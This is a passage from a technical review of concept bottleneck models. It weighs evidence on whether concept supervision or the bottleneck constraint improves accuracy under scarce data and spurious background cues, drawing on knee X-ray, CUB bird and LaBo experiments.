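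This is weaker support for concept supervision than it might seem, because the error Hayashi and Sawada calculate for the bottleneck includes its mistakes on the concepts, while the standard network's error covers only the label. A difference in λ therefore does not measure a difference in label accuracy. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) also proves that a bottleneck with labels for only some of its concepts has a lower Bayesian generalization error than one with labels for all of them, so more supervision does not always lower this kind of error.

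Broader theoretical work examines when labels for intermediate steps reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) uses the example of a car that must react to a vehicle immediately in front of it. Training directly on dangerous situations requires many examples of them, and they are rare. A system can instead learn to detect vehicles anywhere in the image, which are common, and then apply a simple rule about position. The paper shows that splitting a task into meaningful parts this way may substantially reduce the number of examples needed. A bird model could benefit similarly, because it can learn to recognize a hooked beak from photographs of many common species before it has to identify a rare species that has one.

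Most recent work on the question is about language models that write out their reasoning. Researchers can train these models on every reasoning step (chain-of-thought supervision) or only on final answers (end-to-end supervision). *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the number of steps when every step is labelled. When only final answers are labelled, growth is unavoidable in many cases. These results apply to concept bottlenecks only by analogy, because the language models apply the same function repeatedly, while a concept bottleneck has one intermediate layer and two different functions.

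The same literature also explains why a gain is hard to prove in general. Standard results don't account for the extra information that intermediate labels add to each example. *CoT Information* (2025) notes that if we apply those results by simply counting the intermediate labels as part of the output, the number of examples needed still scales as 1/ε for an error of ε, as it does with final labels alone.

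There is also a limit to how many examples the extra labels can save. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that if a learner needs m examples with all M steps labelled to reach an error of ε/24, then about 40M(1 + m)/ε examples with only the final answer are enough to reach ε. In the proof, the learner tries every possible set of yes-or-no values for the missing labels, trains once on each, and uses fresh examples to decide how much to rely on the resulting predictors. A similar argument should apply to a list of yes-or-no concepts. But the limit is very loose. With five steps and a target error of 10%, it allows up to about a 2,000-fold reduction in examples, and trying every set of labels would take an impossible amount of computation.

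Intermediate labels can make a problem harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of tasks in which learning the intermediate step can take arbitrarily many examples, while learning the final answer takes none because it is the same for every task. Similarly, if a dataset contained only goldfinches, a model could name the species without any training, but it would still need examples to predict which birds have a yellow breast.

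### When a cue stops working

More training data reduces the problem of small samples, but it doesn't help when a cue's relationship to the class changes between training and testing. For example, suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, the background (water or land) matches the class 95% of the time, and a feature of the bird, such as webbed feet, matches the class 90% of the time. Within each class, the background and the feature are independent. In the test photographs, the backgrounds are random.

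| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the bird feature | 90% | 90% |

Even a black box with unlimited data and perfect training would learn to follow the background every time. The two cues disagree in 14% of the training photographs, and in those the background is right about 68% of the time, so no way of combining the cues is more accurate. A bottleneck with "webbed feet" as its only concept can't follow this rule if it predicts the concept from the feet. It is 5 percentage points less accurate in training but 40 points more accurate when the backgrounds change. It does better wherever the background matches the class less than 90% of the time. The difference is largest for birds on the wrong background, where the feature rule still gets 90% right and the background rule gets none.

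The example assumes that the link between the concept and the label is stable and that the concept predictor ignores the background. If the test photographs came from a region where the feet matched the class only 60% of the time, the bottleneck would score 60%.

The assumption about the background is harder to satisfy than it seems. Because the background and the feet both correlate with the class, they match in 86% of the training photographs. A concept predictor could therefore use only the background and still classify the feet correctly 86% of the time. Feet are small and often hidden, so the background might well be easier for a network to learn. If the backgrounds were then randomized, that predictor's concepts and the labels based on them would be no more accurate than chance.

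Koh and colleagues argue that real concept predictors may rely less on the background because many species share a concept such as a black wing. The concept therefore appears against many backgrounds and is only weakly linked to any one of them. A species label can be strongly linked to a background if most photographs of that species come from the same kind of place. With only two classes and one concept, sharing doesn't weaken the concept's link to the background, so the example has to assume that the concept predictor relies less on the background. Even with many classes, sharing doesn't remove the shortcut. If every species had its own type of background, a network that could tell all the backgrounds apart could still work out the species and fill in its concepts. Koh and colleagues say they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

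The shortcut also appeared in a test with coloured digits in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Colour was correlated with whether a digit was odd or even in training, and the correlation was reversed at test time. In every model, the networks that predicted the concepts learned the artificial link, including in the paper's own design, which aims to reflect real causes. That design reached about 90% accuracy only after it received the true digit.

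Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar state the requirement mathematically. In their linear setting, a confounder such as "outdoors" is also a direction in the embedding space. For a single concept c and confounders z₁ to z_m, the bias in the fitted predictor is proportional to

```
√( ⟨c, z₁⟩² + … + ⟨c, z_m⟩² )
```

where ⟨c, z⟩ measures the overlap between two directions. The bias is zero only if the concept has no overlap with any confounder. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar consider human concepts unlikely to be entangled with such features, because people have seen the same concept in so many settings. They checked this for a set of cat and dog concepts, after making sure by hand that none described the surroundings. The average overlap with "indoor" and "outdoor" was 0.80 on their scale, compared with 1.65 between the concepts themselves. By the theorem, that would reduce the bias without eliminating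 it.

A concept bottleneck doesn't protect against an unreliable cue if its concept list includes that cue. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a test of two bottleneck designs on real waterbird and landbird images. Both designs used the background when it was available as a concept. Retraining with only bird-related concepts raised performance on the worst groups by 6 to 13 percentage points and also improved the overall result. Retraining with only background concepts lowered worst-group performance by 7 to 12 points, while performance on the groups common in training hardly changed. Much of the robustness therefore depends on whether the people who choose the concepts know which cues are likely to fail.

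Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, put the two assumptions into one bound. They consider a concept model for two classes that trains on a source domain and is then used on a target domain with different data:

```
target error ≤ source error with the true concepts
             + ½ × distance between the domains, measured at the concept layer
             + lowest combined error of any one label predictor on both domains
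             + R × average error of the predicted concepts on the source domain
```

R is a constant. The distance is small if the concept layer has discarded whatever changed, such as the background. The third term is large if concepts relate to the label differently in the two domains, because then no single label predictor works on both. A designer can reduce the last term by predicting the concepts more accurately. However, accuracy on the source domain doesn't reveal whether the predictor uses the feet or the water, which shows up only in the distance term.

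This is an upper limit on a concept model's error, and it doesn't establish that a black box would do worse. An older bound for models in general has much the same first three terms. The distance can be substantial in practice. Xu and colleagues report that standard concept bottlenecks and concept embedding models fell from about 80% accuracy on CUB to about 66% when the backgrounds changed.

The argument about backgrounds also gives no reason to expect a bottleneck to be steadier under other kinds of change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change pictures in controlled ways, either by adding small random shifts to the generator's internal code or by flipping some of the concepts used to generate the picture. They counted how often a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck with the same backbone changed their answers. On birds,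 the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the standard classifier at every strength of both kinds of change, although only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten broad classes, neither model changed its answer often.

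## The case that the extra labels help and the bottleneck does not

A concept bottleneck model trained on n images with k concepts can receive n·k labels that the black box does not. For the knee X-rays, that is 213,400 concept values on top of 21,340 grades. If the bottleneck model grades knees more accurately, the extra labels may be the reason. On this view, the concept labels help, but a network without a bottleneck could use them just as well or better.

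n·k is an upper limit on the extra information. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most of the knee features only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee, and Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. On CUB, the concept labels amount to one species-level table of 22,400 entries. They add nothing about an individual photograph, but the network can learn from them which species share a feature.

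### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Compare the bottleneck with | What both models share | What a bottleneck win would show |
|---|---|---|
| A multitask model | The same images and labels | The constraint itself helps |
| A bottleneck with an added direct path from input to label | The same labels and concept layer | Closing the direct path helps |
| A black box with more final labels | The same annotation budget | Concept labels are the better purchase |

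Koh and colleagues ran the multitask comparison. They added a loss that pushed the activations in the network's last layer to predict the concepts, and tried several weights for it. Their results split the difference between the black box and the joint bottleneck into two steps:

```
                    black box  →  multitask  →  joint bottleneck
knee grade, RMSE      0.441         0.425           0.418
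bird error, %         17.5          16.2            19.9
```

The first step adds the concept labels and the second adds the constraint. On knees, the labels account for 0.016 of the 0.023 improvement, and the remaining 0.007 is within the variation between runs. On birds, the labels remove 1.3 percentage points of error and the constraint adds 3.7. Some of those 3.7 points may arise because Koh and colleagues required high concept accuracy when they chose the joint model.

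These results favour the extra-labels explanation in ordinary tests. However, Koh and colleagues left the multitask model out of their other experiments because it does not support interventions. Their tests with fewer examples and changed backgrounds therefore can't separate the effects of the labels and the bottleneck.

### Why labels need a link to the answer

Concept labels do not help automatically. In the previous section's linear example, with 100 features and five concepts, fitting one least-squares model to the label and the concepts together gives the label the same weights as fitting it alone, because each output has its own 100 weights. A multitask network can benefit from the concept labels because its outputs share hidden layers.

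The formulas of Hayashi and Sawada show how much the sharing matters in linear networks. Both models in this comparison predict the concepts and the label, so their errors cover the same outputs. Suppose there are 100 inputs, five concepts and one label, and the concepts carry all the input's information about the label. The expected error is then roughly λ/n, with these values of λ:

| Model | λ |
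|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 252.5 |
| Multitask, 5 hidden units | 252.5 |
| Multitask, 50 hidden units | 275 |
| Multitask, 100 or more hidden units | 300 |

With five hidden units, the multitask model has to share as much as the bottleneck does, and their errors are the same. With 100 or more, it is equivalent to six separate regressions, and its error is 19% higher than the bottleneck's. So the constraint can help even when both models have the same labels, provided the concept list is complete. If there are more concepts than inputs, however, a wide multitask network has the lower error.

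### A soft constraint in the linear example

When the concepts miss part of the signal, a designer can keep the concept layer and add a second stage to correct it. The first stage below is the ordinary bottleneck. The second fits the bottleneck's errors using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

```
stage 1   bottleneck prediction:   b(x) = v̂'ĉ(x)
stage 2   residual:                r = y − b(x)
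          ridge fit:               minimise  Σ (r − w'x)² + τ|w|²
combined prediction:               b(x) + w'x
```

An infinite penalty τ forces w to zero and leaves the strict bottleneck. With no penalty, and the same examples in both stages, the combined prediction is exactly the direct least-squares model. The best penalty here is 2,000, which is the number of features times the label noise, divided by the missed signal (100 × 1/0.05). The cost of the missed signal then falls from a constant 0.05 to about

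```
100/(n + 2,000)
```

which includes the noise that the second stage picks up. This cost starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the data grow.

| Training examples | Direct | Strict bottleneck | Bottleneck plus ridge correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.11 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.010 |

The corrected model has the lowest excess error in every row, so the hard constraint is unnecessary in this setting. But the concept layer still provides most of the benefit at 200 examples, and the penalty has to be well chosen. With no penalty, the error at 200 examples would return to 1.11. In practice, a designer doesn't know how much signal the concepts miss and would have to choose the penalty using held-out data.

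### What the same money would buy

Concept labels cost money that could have bought more final labels. The table below uses the linear example to compare a strict bottleneck with a direct model trained on as many examples as the same budget allows. All the prices are invented, including the $10 for a final label.

| Cost of each image | Cost of each concept label | Bottleneck examples | Direct examples | Bottleneck error | Direct error |
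|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | 200 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| $0 | $10 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| $50 | $10 | 200 | 366 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| $0 | $2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.058 | 0.028 |

In the first row, five concept labels double the price of an example, and the bottleneck model still performs much better than the direct model. The direct model performs better when a concept label costs as much as a final label. At 200 examples, the break-even price is about $5.20 per concept label. The bottleneck model performs better again when images are expensive, because getting more final labels then means paying for more images. With ten times the budget of the first row, the direct model performs better even though concept labels are cheap.

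Koh and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't test it. They suggest that concept labels may be worth collecting in medicine, where a new case can require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at an image can add a few marks with little extra effort. The knee data partly fit that description. Two expert readers graded every X-ray, with a third to settle certain disagreements, while a single reader recorded eight of the ten concepts. But Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues warn in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) that concept labels can be "as expensive as task labels to obtain".

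The work of labeling birds depends on how the table is filled in. An expert with a field guide could fill in 22,400 entries once and reuse them for any number of photographs. The CUB labels instead came from a majority vote over nearly 3.7 million annotations of individual images.

### Information available only in training

Concept labels are an example of privileged information, which a learner receives during training but not at test time. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) developed a general framework for using such information. Each training example becomes a triplet (x, x*, y), where x* is the privileged part, and the final predictor may use only x. In a medical example from *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), x is a patient's current symptoms, x* is how the symptoms developed over the first three months, and y is the outcome of treatment after a year.

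The original method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. An ordinary support vector machine gives each training example a "slack", the amount by which it violates the margin. SVM+ predicts the slack from x*:

```
slack of example i = w*·φ*(x*_i) + b*
```

Here φ* turns the privileged information into features, and w* and b* are learned. If a note marks an X-ray as blurred, the learner can tolerate an error on that X-ray instead of changing the boundary to fit it. The learner discards this correcting function after training. The method does not require the final prediction to pass through x*, so privileged information can help without a bottleneck.

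With perfect knowledge of the slacks, the bound on the error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, a bound of 0.01 then takes 100 examples instead of 10,000. However, *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) points out that this result requires a simpler class of functions for the privileged information than for the classifier, and that the proof only covers support vector machines of a certain type.

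A later method, which *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) proposed, first trains a teacher model with access to x*. A student that sees only x then learns from both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. Provodin and colleagues repeated one of the method's artificial tests, in which x has 50 features and x* gives each example's exact position relative to the class boundary:

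| Training examples | Accuracy with the teacher | Accuracy without privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The benefit disappears by 2,000 examples, even though the privileged information is about as good as it could be. In other published tests, Provodin and colleagues closed the gap by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. They also tried current methods on four real datasets and found no improvement over a model without privileged information.

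A multitask model may beat a black box because the extra loss changes how the network trains, rather than because the concept labels are informative. This possibility weakens both the extra-labels explanation and the bottleneck one. Training the same multitask model on shuffled concept labels would test it, since shuffling keeps the extra loss but removes the information in the labels.

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate how much privileged information could help from how much it does help. They define its potential as

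```
potential = expected loss never using x*  −  expected loss always using x*
```

The second term is for an ideal predictor that still has access to x* at test time. A real system has to turn that predictor into one that works from x alone, and this step can lose any amount of the benefit. A large potential is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a large gain.

The knee results give a rough analogy. A predictor given the true concept values had an RMSE of 0.16 in the test by Margeloiu and colleagues, compared with 0.441 for the black box of Koh and colleagues. The joint bottleneck closed 0.023 of that 0.281 gap, or about 8%. It may be impossible to close the whole gap, because the concept values include human judgements that can't be predicted perfectly from an X-ray.

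### Richer concept layers and side paths

A side path is a route by which information can reach the label without going through the named concepts. The simplest version, often called a hybrid model, adds unlabelled units next to the concept units. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, instead make each concept richer. For concept i, the network produces one vector for "present" and another for "absent", estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and mixes the two:

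```
ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻
```

A linear layer predicts the label from all the mixed vectors. On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so the linear layer receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. During training, the method also replaces each p̂ᵢ with the true concept value with probability 0.25, to prepare the model for corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on a task built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They took eight yes-or-no attributes, defined one class for each of the 256 combinations, and supplied only six of them as concepts. Six strict yes-or-no values can distinguish only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck limited to them can't identify all the classes. The embedding model avoided this limit and was also 5% more accurate than a network of the same capacity trained without concept labels.

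That result is evidence for concept supervision without a strict bottleneck. As on CUB, the final label already determines the concept labels, so the gain can't come from new facts about individual images. The training set averages about 46 images per class, but for each attribute it has thousands of images that show the attribute present or absent. Concept labels let the network learn an attribute from all of those images. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the network without concepts had a hybrid model's architecture and did not train with the random replacements.

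Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat embedding models and hybrids as versions of one design, in which the label depends on the concepts c and some further information z:

```
p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)      (summed over c and z)
```

One test of reliance on the side-path variable z replaces p(z|x) with a distribution that is the same for every image and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. A score of 100% means the side path never changes the answer. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even at adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. A side-path model's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts lacked the necessary information.

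A model may rely on a side path because its label predictor is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but no linear layer can compute it from them. A side path can supply the missing combinations, such as "first present, second absent". A fair test should therefore also try a strict bottleneck with a more flexible label predictor before attributing the difference to missing concepts.

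Debot and Marra then added a penalty for changes in the prediction when the side path is switched off, much like the ridge penalty in the linear example. In a model with a linear label predictor on CelebA, the penalty shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed side-path units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so most of the reliance on the side path had added very little accuracy.

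*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* narrows the accuracy gap by training the concept-to-label stage to imitate a black-box teacher. This keeps the bottleneck intact, with no side path, but the teacher is another source of supervision, so a fair comparison would use an ordinary network that learns from the same teacher.

### What a direct path can let back in

The main reply to the extra-labels argument is that a strict bottleneck may help because it leaves information out. In the waterbird example from the previous section, adding a direct path around the webbed-feet bottleneck would let the model use the background. Its accuracy would rise from 90% to 95% on the training distribution but fall to 50% with random backgrounds. Ordinary tuning would not reveal the problem, because the model with the direct path would also score higher on held-out photographs from the original source.

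The soft constraint in the linear example has the same weakness. Suppose the missed signal is a spurious cue whose effect reverses at test time. Ignoring it still adds 0.05 to the strict bottleneck's squared error. A model that has fully learned the old effect is now wrong by twice the signal, which adds four times as much squared error, or 0.20. A multitask model runs the same risk because its label output can use anything in the image. The strict bottleneck avoids this risk only if its concept predictor doesn't also pick up the cue.

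A direct path can also make corrections less effective. Koh and colleagues note that the path may carry information about a concept, so correcting the concept's visible value changes only part of what the model uses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts had little effect on accuracy in the hybrid models they tested, although their embedding models responded well. Debot and Marra found that penalising the direct path made models respond more strongly to corrections.

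## Evidence from small training sets

The linear example implies that a bottleneck model is more accurate than a black box when training data are scarce, but loses this advantage as the training set grows. Researchers test this on real images by retraining both models on progressively smaller subsets of a dataset and comparing their errors at each size.

### Fewer X-rays and fewer birds

Koh and colleagues trained their knee and bird models on subsets of the training data. They drew knee X-rays at random from the whole training set. They drew bird photographs separately within each species, so that all 200 species kept a similar number.

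"Concept Bottleneck Models" presents the errors as curves and gives one result in numbers. On knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the data (roughly 5,300 of 21,340 images) performed about as well as the black box trained on all of it, which had an error of 0.441. With the full training set, the sequential model's error was 0.418, so adding the other 16,000 X-rays lowered its error by only about 0.02.

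On CUB, the joint bottleneck and the black box were more accurate than the other bottleneck models at every training set size. The joint model was slightly ahead of the black box when there were few photographs, but the black box was 2.4 percentage points ahead with the full training set of about 30 photographs per species.

The 25% result doesn't show that a bottleneck model could manage with a quarter of the patients, who are the expensive part of such a study. The training set has nearly nine X-rays for each of its 2,456 patients because the study X-rayed both knees over several visits. A random quarter of the X-rays would still include about nine in ten of the patients.

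Tuning is another possible problem. To save computation, Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate on the full dataset and reused them at every smaller size. This can't have inflated the 25% figure, because the black box in that comparison was trained on the full dataset, the size its settings were chosen for. But it casts some doubt on the joint model's slight lead on birds, since the black box may have needed stronger regularisation when there were few photographs.

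The bottleneck model needed a quarter of the X-rays, but each had ten concept values and a grade. That comes to about 59,000 labels, almost three times the black box's 21,340. The extra labels may account for the whole saving in X-rays.

### Why the knees and the birds differ

Concept labels for the knee X-rays give information about each image beyond its grade. The bird labels only show which species share a feature, and this helps less as the number of training photographs per species grows. Training also gave the concepts very little weight in the joint bird model (λ = 0.01), so that model was already close to a black box.

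Koh and colleagues offered their linear analysis as a possible reason for the knee results, but the figures fit it poorly. In that analysis, concept labels save data by reducing the effect of label noise, which is the part of the grade that the true concepts don't explain. This part is small for knees. When Margeloiu and colleagues gave a predictor the true concepts, its error was 0.16, or about 0.03 when squared, compared with a squared error of 0.17 for the sequential model. If most of the sequential model's remaining error is error that no model could remove using the X-ray alone, as the slow improvement beyond 5,300 X-rays suggests, the linear formula allows a saving of about 15% of the training data, far less than the 75% saved in the knee results.

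Concept labels may instead help a deep network find the right features. A label for bone spurs on the inner side of the tibia directs training towards one small region of the image, whereas a grade of 2 could reflect changes anywhere in the joint. The linear analysis can't represent this benefit because its features are fixed in advance.

### Concepts written by a language model

Many of the later few-example results use no concept labels on images at all. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a bottleneck model called LaBo from two pretrained networks, the language model GPT-3 and the image-and-caption network CLIP. It works in four steps:

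1. GPT-3 receives prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" and writes 500 sentences for each class. A smaller language model splits them into short phrases, and a filter removes the class names.
2. A selection procedure chooses up to 50 phrases per class. It favours phrases that match the training images of few classes and that together cover a variety of features.
3. CLIP converts each phrase and each image into a list of numbers. The dot product of the two lists is the image's score for that concept.
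4. A linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. This is the only part whose weights Yang and colleagues fitted to the labelled images.

LaBo's linear layer starts with weights that link each class to the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class. Since every class has the same number of phrases, even before training LaBo picks the class whose phrases best fit the image.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on CLIP's image features. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 datasets, which include birds, aircraft, food, textures and skin lesions.

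| Training images per class | LaBo, % | Linear probe, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| All | 85.7 | 87.4 |

LaBo is 11.7 percentage points more accurate with one image per class, and its lead is gone by four images per class. Yang and colleagues also report an average lead of 1.5 points across the six training set sizes, but that average is positive only because of the one-image and two-image results.

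The one-image results vary widely. On CIFAR-10, which contains images of everyday objects such as cats and trucks, LaBo scored 91.1% and the probe 62.4%. LaBo also scored higher on CUB, by 54.2% to 47.7%, but on Flowers-102 the probe scored 88.1% and LaBo 82.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the Flowers-102 result to GPT-3's descriptions of flowers, many of which mention things a photo can't show, such as a scientific name or the city a flower is named after.

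### What gives LaBo its early lead

LaBo and the probe had the same images and class labels, so extra labels can't explain LaBo's lead. A narrow layer can't explain it either, because LaBo's concept layer for CUB has up to 10,000 units (50 phrases for each of 200 species), far more than the 768 numbers in CLIP's description of an image.

Shorter concept lists did worse. With one phrase per class, average accuracy from a single training image was 41.9%, below the probe's 51.7%. With 50 phrases, it was 63.0%. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theory, short lists are better when examples are few, because every concept adds a weight to learn. LaBo largely avoids this problem because its initial weights are already roughly right.

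Weak tuning of the probe is also an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues searched for the best regularisation strength for each probe, and on ImageNet their probes slightly outperformed those in an earlier paper with every training set size from 1 to 16 images per class. However, they tuned on separate validation sets, which for CUB held 2,000 labelled photographs, so "one image per class" counts only the images used to fit the weights. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its linear-probe accuracy from Yang and colleagues, so any fault in their baseline would carry over.

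The remaining explanation is knowledge from pretraining, and the evidence for it is good. On ImageNet with one image per class, LaBo scored 51.1% with the largest version of GPT-3 and 43.1% with the smallest, while the probe scored 42.3%. Using the smallest version thus removed about nine tenths of LaBo's lead over the probe. With all the training data, LaBo's scores with the four versions of GPT-3 were within 0.2 points of each other.

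The knowledge can also come from sources written by people. Concepts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, gave 49.4% accuracy with one image per class and were slightly more accurate than GPT-3's concepts at every training set size from 2 to 16 images per class.

LaBo's accuracy also depends on the softmax it applies to the weights of its linear layer, which keeps them positive and makes them add up to a fixed total. When Yang and colleagues removed the softmax, average accuracy with one image per class fell from 63.0% to 52.7%, barely above the probe. With two images per class, the version without the softmax scored 7 points below the probe.

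LaBo also uses the names of the classes, an advantage that has little to do with concepts. The probe is trained with an arbitrary code in place of each of the 200 names, such as "goldfinch". Black boxes can use names too. CoOp, for example, gives CLIP each class name surrounded by prompt words that it learns from the training images. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, with 16 images per class and a smaller version of CLIP, CoOp was more accurate than LaBo on three of five datasets. LaBo had already lost its lead over the probe at that training size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead with one image per class comes from the names.

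LaBo's scores may also not measure the concepts they are named after. Yang and colleagues took highly weighted concepts and showed people the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each. On average, people judged that the concept described only 14% of those images, although the low resolution of some datasets made the task harder.

Human-written concepts don't guarantee an advantage when training data is scarce. On CUB, the earlier model CompDL used CLIP to score human-designed class descriptions. With one training image per species, it reached 13.6% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for a linear probe and 35.1% for LaBo on the same version of CLIP.

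### Stronger backbones and newer designs

In a small test on CUB, a stronger backbone ended LaBo's lead over the probe sooner but barely changed its initial size. With the smaller version of CLIP, LaBo led by 6.7 points at one image per species and was about level with the probe at five (55.7% to 55.4%). With the larger version, it led by 6.5 points at one image but trailed by 1.6 points at four.

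He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested in *V2C-CBM* how much of the early lead remains without a language model. They combined common English words into phrases of up to three words, then kept as concepts the phrases that CLIP matched most often to unlabelled web images resembling each class. Average accuracy on ten datasets, with the larger version of CLIP, was as follows:

| Training images per class | Common-word concepts, % | LaBo, % | Linear probe, % |
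|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| 16 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| All | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.9 |

Without GPT-3, the lead at one image per class falls by nearly half, and the lead at two images disappears. The method still uses some outside knowledge, because He and colleagues used the class names to select the relevant web images.

One recent design is an exception to this pattern. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy than a linear probe, both with 1 to 16 training images per class and with the full training data. The model also outperformed a probe that fine-tuned the CLIP encoder. The model learns which parts of the image to attend to for each concept, and an extra training loss pushes the scores of a class's own concepts above those of other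 concepts.

This shows that strong backbones don't always remove the advantage. It is less clear whether the concepts are responsible for it. The ordinary probe receives only CLIP's summary of the whole image, whereas Zhong and colleagues' model also receives separate features for each patch, which make it easier to spot a small mark on a wing. Testing a black box with the same attention layer, trained without concepts, would separate the effect of the concepts from that of the patch features.

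Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use the training data to guide the choice of concepts. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a short list of yes-or-no questions and revises it one question at a time. It drops a question and asks a language model to suggest replacements based on a summary of part of the training data. The language model then answers each candidate question for every training example. BC-LLM uses the rest of the data to decide whether a candidate replaces the old question, so it is likely to reject a plausible but useless suggestion. Finally, it averages the predictions from several of the lists found along the way.

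Feng and colleagues divided CUB into 37 tasks, each to distinguish the species within one bird family. They used half of the photographs for training, an average of about 160 per task. They didn't tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, that the labels were bird species.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.680 | 0.614 to 0.747 |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 0.664 | 0.613 to 0.716 |
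| Bottleneck with human-labelled concepts | 0.658 | 0.591 to 0.725 |
| Bottleneck with language-model concepts, no revision | 0.640 | 0.573 to 0.707 |

BC-LLM has the highest accuracy, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours BC-LLM because GPT-4o-mini, which answers the questions about each photograph, is a far larger and more broadly trained model than ResNet-50. The bottleneck with human-labelled concepts did no better than the black box here, even though the training sets were small.

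In a second test, Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and simulated an outcome that depended on five facts about each patient, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts. This is a favourable case because the outcome depended only on concepts that a language model can read from a note.

These experiments all used language models that are now several generations old. LaBo's accuracy from one image rose with the size of the language model, so a current model might produce a larger lead on small training sets. "Data-efficient" doesn't always refer to such a lead. *Data-Efficient Visual Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method that needs only 50 images per class to generate its concepts, but its accuracy is 6% below that of a CLIP linear probe.

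### Equal tuning and a path around the concepts

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) ran a better-controlled test than the original, using concept labels attached to individual images. They compared a standard network, an ordinary bottleneck model and several hybrids, which could also predict labels from information that bypassed the concepts. They tuned every model separately at every training size.

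They used CUB training sets of six sizes and a collection of artificial images called ConceptShapes. Each artificial image contains two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, and the pair is the label. The nine concepts describe other features, such as the shapes' colour and the background stripes. The hybrids were generally the most accurate models on CUB and on ConceptShapes with 50 to 250 images per class, especially when data were scarce. Since the hybrids had the concept labels without a strict bottleneck, this supports the view that the labels help and the constraint does not.

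Opsahl and Antun also made a version of ConceptShapes in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. This is close to the shuffled-label test for whether an extra training loss helps regardless of its content. The hybrids did no worse than the standard network on this version. In another version, with five informative concepts instead of nine, their lead was slightly narrower. Both results are consistent with the gain coming from useful information in the concept labels.

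The gain on ConceptShapes, however, comes from colour and stripes, which usually match the label but don't define it. Opsahl and Antun set each concept to its typical value for the class 98% of the time. The concept labels therefore helped the networks learn cues that would cause errors if the colours changed.

It is doubtful that the networks learned the concepts on CUB at all. Every concept-based model got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the test images. Opsahl and Antun consider this about as good as guessing, since most concepts are absent from any given bird. The hybrids' higher accuracy on CUB may therefore come partly from how the extra loss changed training, and less from the meaning of the concepts.

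### Wrong and missing concept labels

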